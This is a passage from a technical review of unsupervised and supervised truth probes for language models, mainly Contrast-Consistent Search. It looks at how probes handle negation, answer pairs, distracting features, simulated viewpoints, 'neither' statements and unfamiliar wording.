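The difference contains only truth, and the midpoint contains only association. CCS therefore needs a direction w for which w · t_P is zero and w · t_G is large. Such a direction exists as long as t_G isn't a scalar multiple of t_P.

In principle, this makes CCS better at handling negation than a probe trained on labelled affirmative statements, which mixes t_G with t_P. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the estimated lengths of t_G and t_P are 0.64 and 1. If the two are at right angles and the probe multiplies positions by 5, the Germany sentence scores 3.2 along t_G and its negation scores −3.2, for a total loss of about 0.002. Along t_P, both sentences score 5, so both probabilities are 0.99 and the total loss is almost 2. CCS should therefore reject association,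 even though it is the larger feature.

Schouten and Bloem's work on Llama-2-7B supports this. They took four versions of each statement about a city, with the right or the wrong country and with or without "not", and used a version of their method that finds several contrasting directions at once. The method requires the four versions to be grouped together, but not labeled true or false. The first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second separated them by association (right or wrong country), and the third by polarity (with or without "not"). Bao and colleagues had found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on this model, although they tested an earlier layer. Schouten and Bloem's method always produces directions at right angles, so the right angles between these three, which they stress, are not evidence about the model.

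If "not" doesn't change how a model represents truth, t_G is zero. After step 3, the affirmative and negated versions have the same activation, τ t_P, apart from noise and any other features that "not" affects. This happens even if the model clearly represents the word itself, because all statements on one side have the same polarity and step 3 removes it. The difference between the two versions then contains no truth signal for any loss to recover.

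CCS still returns a direction in such a case, and the loss may well be low. Five hundred pairs provide 1,000 activations. If each has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can usually fit almost any balanced assignment of "true" and "false" to those pairs, with scores that are opposite and far apart. An arbitrary direction can therefore have as low a loss on the training pairs as a truth direction.

### CCS on statements and their negations

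Levinstein and Herrmann ran CCS on LLaMA-30B with literal negations, using the statements about facts and companies that their supervised probes had failed on. The probes consistently reached a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57% in every run, where 50% is the lowest possible score. The table shows results for a probe with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. The last two columns give its average output for each kind of statement.

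| Layer (of 60) | Total loss | Accuracy | Average, affirmative | Average, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.97 | 0.04 |

At layers 56 and 60, the probe had learned to classify almost every affirmative statement as true and almost every negated statement as false. This satisfies both losses, since each pair contains one statement of each kind. Step 3 should prevent this solution, but it only makes the averages of the two sides equal. The two sides' activations can still differ in other ways, such as in their spread around the average, and a probe with a hidden layer can use those differences.

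A linear probe can't do this, because its average score after step 3 is b for both affirmative and negated statements. It therefore can't score all the affirmative statements high and all the negated ones low. In the published version of their paper, Levinstein and Herrmann limit the finding to probes with a hidden layer and thank Daniel Filan for the correction. They add that training linear probes also produced low-loss directions that were uncorrelated with truth, so CCS failed even though step 3 hid "not" as intended when the probe was linear.

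This may be because LLaMA-30B had little or no t_G for these statements at the late layers that Levinstein and Herrmann examined, or because t_G was there and CCS found another direction instead. A supervised linear probe trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements could have distinguished these cases by showing whether truth was linearly readable at all. Levinstein and Herrmann's supervised probes were trained on too few negated statements to settle it. Their statements also varied more in wording than the simple sentences about cities in Schouten and Bloem's experiment, where CCS did find truth.

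### Pairs that differ in the answer

Nearly all the contrast pairs in Burns and colleagues' CCS experiments differ in the answer at the end of the prompt. For a film review, the two answers are "positive" and "negative", and for a story they are two possible endings. Yet Burns and colleagues describe CCS as finding a direction that is "consistent across negations", and the literature often describes contrast pairs as statements and their negations. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that their own pairs resembled the examples in Burns and colleagues' main text more closely than the pairs in the experiments did.

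An answer pair has the same algebra as a literal negation. Let c be +1 if the right answer to a question is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". The model may represent whether the given answer is correct (call this direction t_C) and also what the right answer is (t_Q). After step 3, with equal numbers of questions of each kind, the activations are

"Yes" input: c (t_C + t_Q)

"No" input: c (−t_C + t_Q)

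CCS must find t_C and reject t_Q, so answer pairs also require the model to combine two pieces of information, here the right answer and the given one. When CCS succeeds on these pairs, the model has a representation, readable by a linear probe, of whether an answer fits the question.

The model can do this without processing the word "not". By the end of "Is Berlin the capital of Germany?", it has already computed that "Yes" is more likely than "No" to come next. If the next token is "No", the model only has to register that this was the less likely answer. To judge "Berlin is not the capital of Germany.", it has to apply "not" to what it later retrieves about Berlin and Germany, because "not" comes before the claim is complete. A model could have a strong t_C for answers while t_G is zero for negated statements, and CCS would then work well on answer pairs and fail on pairs that use literal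 negation.

Answering "No" to a question amounts to denying the claim in it, so success on answer pairs shows that a model can encode assertion and denial as opposites, though not that it does so when the denial is inside the sentence. Showing that would take a test on literal negations, or a probe trained on answers and then tested on negated statements.

Another disadvantage of answer pairs is that the answers often differ in more than correctness. Schouten and Bloem looked at COPA, a dataset in which the model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event. CCS was barely better than chance on it. The most prominent contrast between the two choices was whether they described something pleasant or unpleasant, as in guests who "were gracious" and guests who "went hungry". The second most prominent direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy. Inserting "not" changes less of the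 sentence, so literal pairs isolate truth better if the model takes the "not" into account.

Even on answer pairs, CCS recovers less of the truth signal than a probe trained with labels. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" was in the prompt. They fitted probes to easy questions in prompts with "Alice", where the models answered truthfully, and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". On their scale, a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers scores 0 and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scores 1. CCS scored 0.54, while logistic regression, which uses labels, scored 0.75 on the same kind of pairs. The activations therefore contained a truth signal that carried over to Bob's prompts.

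### Polarity-Aware CCS

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) used both kinds of contrast in one experiment. They wrote pairs of statements about social groups, one harmful and one safe, such as "Women are not suited for leadership roles" and "Women excel in leadership roles". They then added "Yes" and "No" to each statement and trained a linear CCS probe on these answer pairs. The loss doesn't link a harmful statement to its safe counterpart, so comparing the trained probe's outputs on the two tests something it wasn't trained to satisfy.

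Each pair of statements gives four probabilities. Call them s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one. If the two statements are opposites, agreeing with the safe one should count the same as rejecting the harmful one, so s⁺ should equal h⁻, and s⁻ should equal h⁺. Sadiekh and colleagues measure this with two numbers:

Polar Consistency = ½ [(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

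Contradiction Index = s⁺ h⁺ + s⁻ h⁻

Polar Consistency is close to zero when the probabilities match as they should, and negative when the probe gives the safe statement the higher probability after one answer and the harmful statement the higher probability after the other. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe gives both statements a high probability or both a low one. The table gives the paper's own made-up examples.

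| Case | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Sides with the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Accepts both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No clear preference | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Neither number is enough alone. The case with no clear preference has the best Contradiction Index of the four, but only because its probabilities are low. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a perfect Polar Consistency of zero and a Contradiction Index of 0.5. Neither number shows which statement gets the higher probability, so Sadiekh and colleagues also measure accuracy, which is how often the probe separates safe statements from harmful ones. In the extended version of the paper, they warn that using a single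 measure may lead to wrong conclusions.

They tested every layer of 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was at least 75% in 28% of layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, but in only 1.6% of layers in smaller models. Instruction-trained versions of the larger models generally had higher accuracy and fewer contradictions than the base versions, which fits Laubrock's finding that fine-tuning can improve how a model represents negated statements.

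In larger models, the layers where probes reached at least 75% accuracy had a median Polar Consistency of 0.055 and a median Contradiction Index of 0.410. In a perfectly symmetrical pair, an index of 0.41 corresponds to probabilities of about 0.71 and 0.29, so these probes were not very confident. A Polar Consistency of 0.055 means that two probabilities that should be equal typically differ by about 0.23. The most accurate probes therefore scored the two statements as only roughly opposite.

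### Replacing "not" with "ttt"

To check that the probes responded to the meaning of "not", Sadiekh and colleagues replaced it with the meaningless string "ttt", as in "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles". In the larger models, this changed Polar Consistency by 0.274 and the Contradiction Index by 0.322 on average. Switching from pairs built with "not" to a set that also included freely rephrased pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. Other replacements, including "moo" and "432", also lowered accuracy wherever it was initially at least 62.5%.

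The probes weren't just detecting "not". In the set built with "not", 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones contain the word, so a probe that called a statement harmful whenever it contained "not" would be about 53% accurate. The drop after the replacement also fits a model that takes "not" into account, because without the word the two statements in many pairs mean nearly the same thing.

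But a nonsense string can disrupt a sentence in other ways, which might partly explain a drop in accuracy. A word like "indeed" or "very", which keeps the sentence grammatical without reversing it, would have been a better control. The control also gave a different result in one of the models trained to detect hate speech, a DeBERTa model. According to the paper's extended version, this model's activations for safe and harmful statements formed much the same pattern with "ttt" as with "not", so the separation between them can't have depended much on negation.

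The wording of the pairs is a bigger problem. Sadiekh and colleagues call this set strict negations, but many of the published examples are looser. "Indigenous cultures are not advanced" is paired with "Indigenous cultures are advanced and vibrant", and "Men should not show vulnerability" with "Men can show vulnerability and be respected". A probe could separate such pairs partly by the friendlier tone of the second statement, much as the most prominent direction in COPA separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones. Most of the statements also express attitudes towards groups, so a model might reject the harmful ones because its training discouraged agreeing with them. The experiment is good evidence that "not" affects what an answer-trained CCS probe reads in larger models, but weaker evidence that the probe would score a factual statement and its exact negation as opposites.

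## Does consistency under negation show that a probe reads belief?

A probe that always gives a statement and its negation opposite scores may still not read what the model treats as true, because other features also reverse under negation. For example, if Alice thinks a film review is positive, she rejects the claim that it is negative, so a probe that tracks Alice's opinion can be just as consistent as one that tracks the truth.

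### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy CCS

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the two CCS losses can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. Take a feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and define a probe that outputs

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The two probabilities sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The table compares a probe that tracks truth with one for which h is 1 whenever the question is about Berlin.

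| Question | Truth probe, "Yes" / "No" | Berlin probe, "Yes" / "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Is Berlin the capital of Germany? | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Is Berlin the capital of France? | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Is Paris the capital of France? | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Is Paris the capital of Germany? | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

Both probes have a total loss of zero, but the Berlin probe gets only half the questions right. Subtracting each side's average doesn't help, because both probes already average 0.5 on the "Yes" side and the "No" side.

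A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing each probability p with 1 − p on any chosen questions reverses the probe's answers to them. If a probe gives 0.88 and 0.27 for the Germany question, the altered probe gives 0.12 and 0.73. Both sums miss one by 0.15, so the consistency loss stays the same. The original confidence loss changes, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetrical version based on the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.12 for both probes. With this correction, for every CCS probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss.

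The theorems don't establish whether a linear probe could produce these outputs from real activations. The Berlin probe must give high scores to Berlin with "Yes" and Paris with "No", and low scores to the other two combinations. This is an XOR of the city and the answer, so with enough training pairs a linear probe can read it only if the model represents that XOR. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they proved only that such probes exist, not that CCS will find them.

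### Bananas, sheds and Alice

One experiment tested what CCS finds in practice, using film reviews followed by "the sentiment of this example is positive" or "negative". The main model was Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Half of the prompts, chosen at random, ended with the word "Banana", and the rest ended with "Shed". CCS's accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. Many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting points, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Logistic regression with labels could still find the sentiment, so the activations did contain it.

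In another experiment, the prompt included Alice's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. CCS found Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe could simply be detecting whether the word attributed to Alice matches the word at the end, rather than a representation of her belief. In an instruction-trained model, T5-FLAN-XXL, they got a similarly clear result only by repeating Alice's opinion several times.

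A third experiment comes closer to belief. The task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company, but it didn't include her answer to the final question. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. Such a probe would be hard to detect, because it is consistent and usually right. The effect didn't appear in T5-FLAN-XXL, where CCS was accurate on companies too.

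Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, has suggested that a model may contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. If a viewpoint is consistent, a probe that tracks it will give opposite scores to a claim and its denial.

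All of these experiments used pairs that differ in the answer, not in whether they contain "not". A stray word may affect CCS less when the pairs use literal negation, because CCS would have to find the XOR of that word and "not". Marks found an XOR of this kind in Llama-2-13B, but it was weak. A character's viewpoint could still be a problem, because it reverses under "not" just as truth does.

### Removing the distraction

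Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, developed a way to remove distractions like "Banana" without labels. To see how it works, let c be +1 if "Yes" is the right answer and −1 if "No" is, and let b be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". As before, t_C is the direction for whether the given answer is correct. Call the direction for the XOR of the added word and the answer v. Ignoring other features, the activations after the usual subtraction are

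"Yes" input: c t_C + b v

"No" input: −c t_C − b v

Both directions reverse between the two inputs, so both satisfy CCS, and the search tends to find the longer one.

Laurito and colleagues first average the two original activations in each pair. This cancels everything that reverses with the answer, but leaves features that both inputs share, such as the presence of "Banana". A clustering algorithm then groups similar averages, ideally putting the "Banana" pairs in one group and the "Shed" pairs in another. They do the usual subtraction and rescaling separately within each group. In the "Banana" group, b v is the same for every "Yes" input, so the subtraction removes it. The truth term, c t_C, remains because it varies from question to question.

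The table shows average accuracies on Mistral-7B. "Professor" means the prompt opened with instructions for a careful Professor Smith to take each claim literally and avoid common myths.

| Experiment | CCS | CCS with cluster normalisation | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| General claims, plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 81% |
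| General claims, "Professor" prompt | 76% | 76% | 81% |

The method recovered much of the accuracy lost to the random words and to Alice's stated opinion. It did not change the gap between the plain and "Professor" prompts, where there was no distracting feature to remove. Laurito and colleagues also say the method can't separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. A character's verdicts vary from question to question, as the correct answers do, so subtracting a group's average removes neither.

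Their results also suggest that the problem is less severe than it first appeared. Alice's stated opinion misled CCS in several models, but less than in the original experiments. When they repeated the anti-capitalist Alice experiment on three models, CCS was accurate with or without the new method. The best evidence that CCS can pick up a simulated belief therefore comes mainly from Chinchilla.

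Cluster normalisation could backfire on pairs that differ in "not". It relies on the average of a pair containing no information about truth, which Laurito and colleagues say seems to hold in practice but needs further study. Under the two-direction model, however, the average of a statement and its negation contains τ t_P, the association between the things named. The algorithm might therefore put "Berlin is the capital of Germany" in one group and "Berlin is the capital of France" in another. Every affirmative statement in the first group would then be true and every negated one false. Subtracting the group's separate averages for affirmative and negated statements would remove t_G, the direction that CCS is supposed to find.

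### Statements that are neither true nor false

The rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one also assumes that one of them must be true. But a model has no reason to accept either "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where both names are invented, or its negation. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, by Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad, argues that probes need a third category, "neither", for such statements.

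They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their statements covered the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, with and without "not". For each model, they trained three linear probes, each separating one category (true, false or neither) from the other two. The training method selects the tokens with the clearest signal instead of always using the last one, and a final step turns the three scores into probabilities. These probes identified the three categories better than two-way probes did. The two-way probes, including TTPD, could label a statement "neither" when their output was uncertain, but they often classified statements with invented names as true or false with high confidence.

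To test whether truth and falsehood are opposites, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared the direction of the "true" probe with that of the "false" probe. The cosines were less negative than −1, the value for exact opposites. They also computed the effective rank of the two directions, which is 1 if they lie on a line and 2 if they are perpendicular and equally long. The average was 1.93 for their probes and 1.73 for a simpler three-way probe. They conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically.

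The comparison can't establish this, because the "neither" statements affect both directions. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" statements at (0, 2). True and false are then exact opposites. If we build each direction by subtracting the average of the other two categories, we get

"true" direction: (1, 0) − (−0.5, 1) = (1.5, −1)

"false" direction: (−1, 0) − (0.5, 1) = (−1.5, −1)

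The cosine between the "true" and "false" directions is (−2.25 + 1) / 3.25, or about −0.38. The directions aren't opposite, because both must also point away from the "neither" statements. Without that category, the "false" direction would be the reverse of the "true" one by construction, and the cosine would be −1. The study fits its probes with a different method, but for the same task.

A more direct test would compare the probabilities for each statement with those for its negation. If a model is consistent, adding "not" should swap the probabilities of "true" and "false" and leave the probability of "neither" unchanged, as in this made-up example.

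| Statement | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany. | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany. | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Staakess is in Marbate. | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Staakess is not in Marbate. | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The probabilities of "true" add up to 0.95 for the Berlin pair but only 0.10 for the Staakess pair, although the model treats both pairs consistently. A "neither" category is therefore a problem for two-way probes, but truth and falsehood can still be opposites. A two-way probe could satisfy negation symmetry by giving both Staakess sentences a score of zero, or a probability of 0.5, but this would look the same as equally strong evidence on both sides. CCS's confidence loss would also push the probe to label one sentence true and the other false.

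It's also unclear what the "neither" signal represents. All of the "neither" statements contain invented names, so the probe may be detecting unfamiliar words instead of a lack of knowledge about the claim.

### How stable is the boundary?

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, added familiar "neither" statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They then tested how far the boundary between "true" and "not true" moves when a researcher counts some of the "neither" statements as true. In 21 models, they retrained a linear probe with the new labels and measured

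retraction rate = true statements no longer classified as true / true statements originally classified as true

The median rates were below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. The effect was much larger when the researchers changed the prompt instead of the probe. They put 100 of the "neither" statements before each question and asked the model whether a real statement was correct. When the added statements were about invented cities, the median model stopped accepting just over half of the true city statements it had accepted before. The figure was 27% when they were about fictional cities, and 17% when the researchers used only fictional statements that are true in their stories.

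Dies and colleagues treat both experiments as measures of how stable a model's beliefs are, but the low rates for probes are less informative. Real true statements keep the label "true" during retraining, and the activations don't change. A probe with thousands of weights can often learn to classify the invented statements as true while still classifying the real ones as true. Changing the prompt can alter both the activations and the model's answer, so the experiments don't show that the internal representation stays stable while the answers change. Showing that would require applying a fixed probe to the same statement after different contexts.

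### A premise that is incorrect

Schouten and colleagues applied fixed probes in different contexts. They gave Llama-2 and OLMo models a premise followed by a hypothesis, and checked whether the probability the probes assigned to the hypothesis changed as it should. In an example from one dataset, the premise is that someone is looking at a picture and that "Four children are playing in some water" is a correct description of it. The hypothesis is that the children are wet. The researchers deny a premise by calling it "incorrect" rather than by adding "not". The other dataset uses premises from school science, such as "December is during the winter for New York."

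Their probes are consistent under denial by design. As in CCS, the probability of a hypothesis is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, but here p⁺ is the probe's output when the text calls the hypothesis correct, and p⁻ is its output when the text calls the hypothesis incorrect. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ gives the probability of the denial, so the two probabilities always add up to one, whatever the activations contain.

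Despite this consistency, the probes misread the context. The table gives average probabilities from logistic regression probes on Llama-2-7B, at the layer with the highest accuracy. The probes were trained on texts with affirmed premises.

| Premise | Science | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the hypothesis, called correct | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Supports the hypothesis, called incorrect | 0.60 | 0.81 |
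| None | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Contradicts the hypothesis, called incorrect | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Contradicts the hypothesis, called correct | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For the pictures, a supporting premise raised the probability by 0.39 when the text called it correct and by 0.30 when the text called it incorrect, so the denied premise kept about 77% of its effect. For science, it kept about 24%.

A model could sensibly treat a denied premise in two ways. It could follow the text and stop counting the premise as support, or it could ignore the word "incorrect" if the premise is true according to what it learned in training. The second option makes sense for school science but not for a picture that isn't in the model's input. The probes came closer to the reverse, responding strongly to "incorrect" for science and only weakly for pictures.

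For the pictures, it is reasonable for some support to remain when the premise is rejected. A person who rejects "Four children are playing in some water" may object only to the number of children, who could still be wet. But for the probes in the table, the average effect of an unrelated premise was 58% of the real premise's effect for science and 72% for pictures. Even strings of random characters had more than half the effect of a real premise.

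Schouten and colleagues also tested whether moving a premise along the belief direction changes the hypothesis's position along it. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they moved the activations at the end of affirmed premises towards "false". Hypotheses that the premise supported became less probable, by up to about 10 percentage points, and those it contradicted became more probable. The model therefore seems to use something along this direction when it draws inferences, even though the probes also respond to irrelevant text.

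### What else would make it a belief?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief. A representation can meet each condition to varying degrees.

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it follows the rules of logic or probability, and doesn't depend on how we phrase a claim.
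- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when deciding what to output.

Consistency under negation is part of coherence. If a probe indicates that a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should also indicate that the model strongly disbelieves that Paris is not in France. Coherence also covers combinations of claims, as in "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and differently worded versions of the same claim.

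Herrmann and Levinstein argue that coherence alone is too weak to show that a probe reads belief, because other properties also satisfy it, such as being true in some other possible world or being believed by most Westerners. More varied tests could rule out majority belief, since most Westerners believe neither a claim nor its negation when opinion is evenly split. Truth in another world is harder to rule out, because a fully described fictional world obeys the same logic as the real one. We could tell which world the probe tracks only by testing it on claims that are true in one and false in the other.

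An accuracy test rules out the Berlin probe, and would rule out a probe that follows the anti-capitalist Alice if the test included companies. But researchers can only measure accuracy on questions with settled answers, where the truth usually matches expert consensus and what is easy to look up. Herrmann and Levinstein cite the early probes that failed on negated statements as an example of relying on accuracy alone.

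Uniformity also matters for negation. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if the direction of truth reverses between topics, researchers need a different method to read it in each one. By the same standard, a probe that works on negated statements only after a researcher reverses its sign doesn't read a single representation of truth.

Evidence that models use the directions these probes find comes from interventions. Besides the experiment on premises, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the activation just before the ending of statements such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia" along each probe's truth direction. They compared how this affected the probability of the right ending and of a random ending of the same length. On a standardised scale, the difference was 0.44 for their "true" probe, 0.41 for TTPD and 0.16 for a mass-mean probe. TTPD's direction therefore affects what models output,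 even though TTPD was poor at recognising statements that are neither true nor false.

### Unfamiliar wording

Coherence also requires a probe's verdict to survive changes in wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested how well probes could separate true from false statements as the wording became less like the text models learn from. They changed the statements in several ways, including adding typing errors and stray punctuation, using the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translating them and negating them. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity:

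perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token)

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A higher perplexity means that the model predicts the text less well.

Across ten models and four datasets, separation generally got worse as perplexity rose. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AUCs on the simplest dataset started at 0.96 or above and fell with errors, punctuation and unusual word order. Translation lowered the AUC without raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity as measured by perplexity can't explain every decline. Larger models weren't reliably more robust, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had the steepest decline with a neural-network probe.

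Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version of the text, so these declines are not just failures to generalise from normal text to altered text. Adding "not" changed neither the perplexity nor the AUC of the linear and neural-network probes, and the researchers conclude that the representation of truth is robust to negation. But because they had trained new probes on the negated statements, those probes, like Laubrock's, could have succeeded by detecting association and reversing the sign. The unchanged AUC therefore isn't evidence of a general truth direction.

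Negation affected the model's own answers more. When the researchers asked it to choose between "correct" and "incorrect", its AUC was noticeably lower on the negated statements, although their perplexity was about the same as that of the affirmative ones. Unfamiliar wording is therefore unlikely to be the main reason models struggle with "not" in short factual sentences. If a negated sentence also has typing errors or an unusual structure, a model may have trouble with both the negation and the wording.

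Checking only for negation symmetry could miss this loss. Suppose a probe scores a clearly written statement at 3 and its negation at −3, which gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. If typos shrink the scores to 0.3 and −0.3, the probabilities become 0.57 and 0.43. They still add up to one, but the signal is a tenth as large, and variation between statements could easily hide it. Measuring the AUC separately for affirmative and negated statements with the same typos would reveal the loss.
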